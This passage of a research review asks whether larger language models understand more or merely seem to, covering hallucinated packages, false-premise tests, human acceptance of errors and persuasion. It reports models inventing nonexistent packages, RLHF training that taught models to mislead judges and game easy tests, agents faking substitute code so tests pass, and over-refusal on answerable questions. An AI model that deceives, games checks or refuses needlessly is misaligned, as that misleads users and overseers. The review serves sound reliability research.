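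Despite these complications, the evidence still supports the claim that larger models recall more facts. The pattern holds in Hron and colleagues' experiment, which involved no post-training, and within families of models that the same developer trained in similar ways. There is no comparable evidence that size makes a model better at declining questions it can't answer. On AA-Omniscience, larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

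### What fewer factual errors show about understanding

Larger models score higher on SourceVerify, which gives no credit for a title that is only plausible. Sounding better would not raise their scores on a test that ignores style, so larger models are right more often as well as more fluent.

A model can recall more facts without understanding more. In Freeborn's account of understanding as compression, a founding year is one of the details that the rule leaves open. A model that remembers more founding years has stored more details that it could not have derived from any rule, as a longer encyclopedia does. Such facts are therefore among the worst for measuring a model's understanding, even though they are the best for measuring its size.

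Reasoning and recall of facts can change separately. Recent small models reason better than older ones of the same size but don't recall more obscure facts, so a test of recall would not show their improvement in reasoning.

Knowledge still matters for understanding, because applying a rule requires knowing it. Supplying the relevant facts removed most errors on Kim and colleagues' questions about whether a rule applied. A larger model might therefore do better on such questions only because it recalls more of the rules. To find out whether it is also better at using them, researchers have to put the facts in the question or first check that both the larger and smaller models can recall them.

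## Requests about things that do not exist

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, it may have forgotten or confused something true. A question about something that doesn't exist rules this out. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 models to load a program's settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist on npm, the public registry of ready-made JavaScript code. Sixteen of the models made something up. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

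### Why the request should have no answer

A program may fail an ordinary test because it contains a slip or because it depends on something the model invented. Dasu and colleagues separate the two by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it refers to. The debugger could fix a sorting program that stops one item too early, but not a program that imports a package nobody has published. Every attempt to fulfil an impossible request has this second kind of fault.

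When a request asks for something that does not exist, a model cannot have memorised a correct solution, but it may have memorised the correct refusal. For example, textbooks state that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and a model can repeat this without following the proof. A request about a newly invented package name avoids this problem, because the model cannot have memorised that the package does not exist.

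A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such requests, so researchers also need solvable ones. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 impossible requests and made 91 solvable controls by changing the impossible requests as little as they could. One impossible request is for a distributed database with three guarantees that provably cannot all hold, and its control drops one of them. Only one of the 1,547 responses to controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models were not generally cautious. About 5% of the responses to controls contained inventions, and models that invented more on the controls also tended to invent more on the impossible requests.

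Tests that include answerable questions as controls can distinguish models that make up answers from models that decline too often. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. It made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in Qwen3-8B, which abstained on every question that had no supported answer but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions without supported answers and 6% of the answerable ones. It answered 48% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked Qwen3-8B above Qwen3.5-9B, even though Qwen3-8B was less useful.

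Know2Guess reports another problem with its questions. Given a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one, a simple classifier trained only on letter and word patterns would pick out the unanswerable one 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "composer" helped it identify the invented questions. A model could therefore abstain because of a question's style. Controls that differ from the impossible requests by a small edit make it harder to rely on style.

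### Impossible tasks and unpublished packages

Across all 17 models, 54% of the responses to impossible requests were hallucinations, which here means they relied on something that doesn't exist or can't be true. Another 31% were refusals. The rest were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name.

Dasu and colleagues grouped the models by size. The table shows how often each group hallucinated on theoretical impossibilities and on plausible inventions, such as fictional packages and software features. The last column covers only fictional packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust.

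| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible inventions | JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Hallucinations fell by about three fifths on theoretical impossibilities from the group of smallest models to the group of largest, but by less than a third on plausible inventions. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognise what is impossible as they get larger, but not what merely does not exist.

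That is a little too simple, because the theoretical category includes algorithms that nobody has devised, such as "Zeta-Gradient BFS", and the largest models did much better on those too. Size is also confounded with age, since all four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and all five of the largest date from 2025 or 2026.

Pairs of models from the same family give a fairer comparison, but their results differ. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss 20B and 120B both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on plausible inventions (80% against 79%). In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, however, the overall hallucination rate fell from 69% with 7 billion parameters to 37% with 32 billion.

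In 66% of the hallucinations, the model gave no warning. In another 19%, it said the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. In most of the rest, it solved a different problem without saying so. These shares are approximate, because the model that classified the responses agreed with human labels on the type of hallucination only 67% of the time.

Hedging accounted for 29% of hallucinations in the three models that hallucinated least, compared with 4% in the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. But even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate, described one fictional package as a Microsoft product, which would give a reader less reason to check.

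### Asking whether a thing exists and asking what it means

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked directly about an invented concept's existence, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters failed to deny or question it 16.2% of the time. When asked what the concept meant, they explained it 33.4% of the time. Asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 answered North Tarrytown, New York.

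Google's closed models show a larger gap. When asked directly, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted that 6% of a sample of invented terms existed, but it explained 42% of them. So it explained at least a third of the terms without accepting that they existed, and its explanations left out the doubt in its direct answers. This doesn't prove that it could tell real terms from invented ones, since it might also deny that an obscure real term exists.

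Some of these explanations may be reasonable. A doctor could take the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. The benchmark allows a model to guess at a meaning from a term's parts, but counts an explanation stated plainly as a hallucination. A phrase can be absent from billions of documents and still make sense. This objection doesn't apply to an invented train crash.

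The effect of size was inconsistent here as well. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of invented terms that models explained fell from 23% with 1.7 billion parameters to 8% with 14 billion, then rose to 14% with 32 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama explained 26%, and the 70-billion-parameter one 51%. However, the two Llama models came from different releases, so post-training may account for the difference.

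### Package names that models suggest themselves

Few users will ask for a package that doesn't exist, but models also suggest such packages unprompted. Spracklen and colleagues measured this in models from 2023 and 2024 by asking ordinary programming questions and checking every package the models mentioned. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models. The best rate was no lower than before, at 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the worst was 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Open models had improved a great deal, from an average of 21.7% in the earlier study to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the later one.

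The two best rates are not strictly comparable. Churilov first obtained 4.62% for Claude Haiku 4.5, then removed false alarms, such as correct code in which a package's name differs from the name used to import it. If the 2024 figure contains similar false alarms, GPT-4 Turbo's true rate was below 3.59%, and the best of the newer models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. The newer models were also not their makers' strongest, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal thinking.

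All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests that they learned from the same web pages, which often call a package by an informal name, or that they extended the same naming conventions too far. Attackers can publish malicious code under these names, which models from several companies recommend.

A program can check whether a suggested package is in the registry before anyone installs it. Dasu and colleagues estimate that such checks could flag the 47% of hallucinations that install, import or call something that does not exist. Registry checks would miss another 43%, which use only real code but make false claims about what it does.

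A package in the registry may still be the wrong one, or malicious. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study had been registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. We also can't tell from a failed lookup what a model will do next. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) found that AI agents that could not install a required package usually wrote a substitute that made the tests pass.

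### Closed frontier models

Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly because they needed to know each model's size. Their finding about model size may not hold for the strongest closed models.

The closest test on such a model is in the system card, or release report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic asked its models whether made-up concepts existed, and then asked about the same concepts as if they were real. It counted a model as dishonest if the model rejected a concept the first time and went along with it the second, so a model that was fooled both times would not count as dishonest. Mythos Preview was the most consistent model tested. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, gives its honesty rate as 80.0%, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

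Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on 500 requests that needed a tool it didn't have and 500 that lacked something essential, such as an attachment. According to the same summary, the model avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the first set and 93.8% of the second. Earlier Claude models had often written fake output, as if they had run the missing tool. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model invents missing inputs less often than previous models, but its honesty section lists no test of false premises.

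Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a test called BullshitBench, which has 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them, GPT-5.4 to 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37%. Among models of known size, larger ones tended to do better, but there were large exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 objected to 13%, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 objected to 78%. More thinking did not reliably help. Arena does not mention any control questions that made sense, so a high score could partly reflect a habit of objecting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers.

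These results suggest that developers can train models to question a false premise. The results can't show how much model size contributes, because the companies don't disclose the sizes of their closed models.

### Imitation or missing knowledge

Critics could take the invented packages as proof that models imitate documentation without understanding what it describes. Some of Dasu and colleagues' other results fit this view. Models mostly caught misspelled names of real packages, hallucinating on only 14% of those requests, but they hallucinated on 94% of requests for well-spelled fictional npm packages. They also hallucinated more often when a request was phrased as work on internal documentation (64%) than when it was phrased as coming from a learner (43%). A model that checked whether a task was possible should not be so sensitive to how the request is worded.

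But a pure imitator should write code for an impossible task as readily as for a fictional package, and the largest models did not. They may have recalled some famous impossibility results from textbooks, but recall is a weaker explanation for how they handled requests with contradictory requirements. One request was for code that always acquires two locks, A and B, in the same order, while one part of the program takes A first and another takes B first. A model has to compare the requirements to see the problem. The largest models did much better than the smallest on these requests too, which is evidence of some understanding.

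A second reading is that models understand the principles but can't tell a name they haven't seen from one that nobody has published. No principle rules out dotenv-vault-lite, and someone could publish it tomorrow. The registry holds about 4.2 million packages, far more than any programmer could know. Jung and Gonen's results support this reading, because models treated invented concepts much like rare real ones. Across models and types of question, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts and at 0.31 with those on common ones.

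On this reading, a model's answer about the invented package is weak evidence of whether it understands programming, because knowing which names are taken is not part of the structure of programming. Even so, a programmer who didn't recognise the name would look it up or say so rather than document the package. A model can't rule the package out if it doesn't know which names are taken, but that ignorance doesn't explain why it describes the package's options.

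Ignorance also does not explain why some models voiced a doubt and then wrote the code, or why some explained terms they would not say existed. In those cases, doubt did not stop the models from answering. Rewards for guessing may contribute. Familiar parts of a name may also contribute, if they suppress a refusal as familiar names did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) offers another explanation, that models check whether they have enough information to answer but not whether it is true. When a question asked for the total value of some goods but gave no price, a model answered that the total could not be determined. When the question included an invented price of $3 each, the model calculated $42. That is a fair answer to a question beginning "Given that", but in other cases models attributed the invented figure to the source text. A request for dotenv-vault-lite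 likewise supplies a name and a purpose, which is enough for a model to write plausible code.

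## Whether wrong answers become more convincing as models grow

The critics' third claim, that errors become harder for people to notice, is about readers who believe a model's mistakes. A programmer who asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist, may believe the model's instructions or may look for the package and discover the mistake. The instructions are equally wrong in both cases, but they mislead the programmer only in the first.

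### Three ways to count errors

The error rate is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The acceptance rate is the share of those wrong answers that people believe. Multiplying the two gives accepted errors, the share of all answers that are wrong but people believe. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Error rate | Acceptance rate | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
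| Small model | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Larger model | 15% | 60% | 9% |

Readers are twice as likely to believe a wrong answer if it comes from the larger model. But the larger model gives fewer wrong answers, so someone who reads 100 answers from each model believes 9 wrong ones from the larger model and 12 from the small one. The critics' worry is therefore correct about how likely readers are to believe a given wrong answer, but not about how many wrong answers they believe in total.

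The acceptance rate measures how well human checking protects against a model's errors. Readers catch 70% of the small model's errors but 40% of the larger one's, so an organisation that relies on people to catch mistakes is less protected with the larger model. The number of accepted errors measures how often the model still misleads someone.

Accepted errors become more common only if the acceptance rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In the example, people would have to accept more than 80% of the larger model's errors. A model with an error rate below 12% would mislead people less often than the small one even if they believed all its errors. But these are shares of answers, and people may use a better model more. If they asked the larger model twice as many questions, they would believe 18 wrong answers instead of 12.

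The acceptance rate can also rise without any answer becoming more convincing. Suppose half of the small model's 40 errors are blunders nobody believes, and people believe 60% of the other 20, which gives the 12 accepted errors in the table. If the larger model avoids all the blunders and five of the subtle errors, 15 subtle errors remain, and people still believe 60% of them. The acceptance rate doubles from 30% to 60% only because the blunders are gone. To find out whether the larger model's wrong answers are also more convincing, researchers have to compare the two models on questions that both get wrong.

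### More right answers, but not fewer wrong ones

As language models grew in the early 2020s and were trained with more computation, their share of correct replies rose, but their share of incorrect replies did not fall. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Among models without post-training, the share of incorrect replies rose considerably. Avoidant replies became rarer as models grew. Post-training reduced them further, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

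Some avoidant replies were refusals, but models without post-training often produced text that did not answer the question at all, so the smaller models' avoidance doesn't mean they knew their limits. The change still matters to readers, because a reply that doesn't answer the question is unlikely to mislead anyone, whereas a plausible wrong answer might.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people from an online panel, mostly without special expertise, to mark replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The participants seldom marked wrong answers as correct on easy additions or on many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks they often did, even when they could tell that a question was hard. The researchers broke down these results by the difficulty of the question, not by the size of the model, so the results don't show whether people miss a larger share of a larger model's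 errors.

The error rates are also out of date. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of the questions, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of a harder version. At those rates, GPT-5 would mislead people more often than Fable even if they believed only just over a quarter of GPT-5's wrong answers and all of Fable's. Size may not explain the improvement, though.

### Training a model to win approval

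Post-training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without changing the model's size. One kind of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers people prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two models of 7 billion parameters each. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

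The researchers trained the reading model to score well with an automatic judge that imitated human ratings. One version of the judge had learned from ratings of similar arguments, and another from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

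Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the arguments, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. The table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after the training, so the rise in acceptance rates can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
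|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. The reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented better evidence for them, such as statistics. The programs became harder to read. One passed all four tests its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved, and the acceptance rate rose much less.

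*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in the code for the reading experiments. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The automatic judge received no passage, so it could reward arguments only for how they sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference version of the experiment, using full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

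Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the judge's information to make the design realistic. But a developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the judge enough information to recognise them.

The criticism does not affect the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. People did accept more of the trained models' errors. In the original version based on general preferences, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. Given the acceptance rates in the table, accepted errors rose from roughly 22% of answers to 35%. Both measures got worse, unlike in the invented example. However, the faults suggest that this happened because the training had no way to reward the truth, and ordinary post-training may have a smaller effect. The passages were also too long to read in three minutes, so people with more time would probably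 have caught more errors.

### What people can tell from an explanation

People also accept errors because a model's explanations do little to help them spot one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, estimated the probability that each answer was right.

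The researchers scored these estimates by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often a person had more confidence in the right one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect judgement gives 100%. The participants averaged 59 or 60% for each of the three models, while the probabilities the models gave their answers scored 75 to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but people could not get most of it from the explanations.

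In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" made people less confident. When the researchers kept only the cases in which an explanation's stated confidence matched the model's own confidence, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the standard explanations.

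The researchers picked questions on which each model's confidence varied widely, so all three were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Because this removed much of the usual accuracy gap between weaker and stronger models, the three models' similar scores don't show that size makes no difference.

Even a model that reported its confidence faithfully would fail to flag many of its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews similar measurements on factual questions, where models' own confidence typically scores 70 to 85%. At that level, a model that withheld enough doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its right answers.

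### Specialists checking work in their own field

Readers who know a subject should catch more errors, but they still miss many. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check AI-written research reports. The specialists had published in the reports' fields and had chosen the questions themselves. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests. One in five of these was true, and the researchers had put an error into each of the others, such as a misattributed source or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence.

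The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they had to pass these tests to receive full pay. Four fifths of the claims were false, so they misjudged between 24% and 49% of the false ones, depending on how many of the true ones they misjudged.

The specialists did much better with help. In later rounds, an AI checker that reached a different verdict from the current one on a claim had to give its evidence, and the specialist decided which verdict had better support. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. An acceptance rate therefore depends on how people check as well as on who they are. A model could become harder to check unaided even while people with good tools caught more of its errors.

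The researchers planted these errors, so the results measure how well people check answers, not how convincing a model's own mistakes are. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists evaluated models' answers to questions about scholarly papers. Some wrong answers included background or speculation that obscured the main error and made checking harder, so longer answers can hide mistakes even from experts. Neither study compared models of different sizes.

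### Persuasion and accuracy at different sizes

The best evidence on whether larger models are more convincing comes from political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Models tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue, and the researchers then compared their agreement, on a 100-point scale, with that of people who had not had such a conversation. The study included open models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters that had all received the same post-training.

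Among these models, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.83 points of persuasion. The largest used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, which corresponds to a difference of nearly 7 points. When post-training stayed the same, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate in their factual claims, which is evidence that scale does more than make models sound convincing. But a model can make accurate claims about a policy from memory, so the result doesn't establish that larger models understood the issues better.

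Post-training could make a model more persuasive but less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computation, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

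False claims did not seem to persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, better predicted how persuasive a model would be. On average, models made 5.6 such claims in a conversation, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive produced 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. A listener would hear six or seven false claims instead of about one, mostly because the model made so many more claims.

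### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive several companies' leading models and skilled people were in text chats. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

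Much of this advantage came from how much the models wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers later limited the models to human length and speed, the models made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had returned after further coaching.

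People in these chats hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". The question may have missed some doubts, since an honest mistake isn't a lie. But people's sense of having learned a lot was tied to inaccurate claims as strongly as to accurate ones. If people can't tell which claims are false, a model that makes more claims can leave them with more false beliefs even if its error rate stays the same.

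### Persuading people and seeming to understand

Persuading people is different from seeming to understand a subject. A political position often has no agreed right answer, so someone who adopts it hasn't necessarily accepted an error. A speaker can also change what people do without seeming to understand anything. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a model raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The result doesn't show whether the donors thought the model understood poverty. Conversely, a student may accept a wrong calculus answer because the model seems to understand the subject, even though it made no attempt to persuade.

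The ratings people gave their partners after the political chats come closer to measuring apparent understanding. When the researchers shortened and slowed the models' messages, ratings of the strength of their arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100, and so did ratings of how much people had learned. The models had less opportunity to show their knowledge, but their training and knowledge were the same, so apparent understanding can change a lot without any change in underlying ability.

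### A study that would measure both sides

To test the critics' worry directly, researchers would have to measure both how much larger models understand and how much they seem to understand, using the same models and questions. They could take one family of open models in four or more sizes and give every size the same post-training. Doing this once with post-training that rewards approval and once with post-training that rewards correctness would show whether the reward matters more than size.

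Every model would answer the same new questions. For each concept, the model would explain it and then use it in several varied cases, including some where the usual method fails. The answers would give a potemkin rate for each model size. The questions would supply the necessary facts, so better recall would not help.

Judges who know the subject but don't have the answers would then read a model's explanation and predict what share of the new cases the model would solve. In a separate task, they would read a mix of right and wrong solutions and say which they accepted. No judge would know which model had written an answer or see the same question twice. Because long explanations raise readers' confidence, the researchers would also need a version in which every model wrote to the same length.

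The predictions would put apparent and tested understanding on the same scale. Suppose judges expect a small model to solve 50% of the cases and it solves 40%, while they expect a larger one to solve 90% and it solves 60%. The larger model would understand more, contrary to the critics' claim, but the judges' overestimate would have grown from 10 percentage points to 30. The critics would therefore be right that understanding had not kept pace with appearances.

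Existing studies supply most of the parts, but none of those in the table combines them.

| Study | Several sizes with the same post-training | Tests of explanation and use | People judge what is right | Judges know the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but not by model size | Mostly not |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Yes | No | No, they report their opinions | Not required |
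| Wen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, for programs |
| Steyvers and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Mostly not |
| Huang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with planted errors | Yes |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No such judges |

The study would have to be large because good models make few errors. To estimate an acceptance rate of about 60% to within five points, with 95% confidence, researchers need around 370 wrong answers. If 15% of a model's answers are wrong, they would need to collect about 2,500 answers from that model alone. They could save work by showing judges a higher proportion of wrong answers, but people who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than ordinary readers. Comparing only the questions that every size of model got wrong would require even more answers.

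Outside researchers could run this study only on open models, because they can't give several sizes of a closed model the same post-training.
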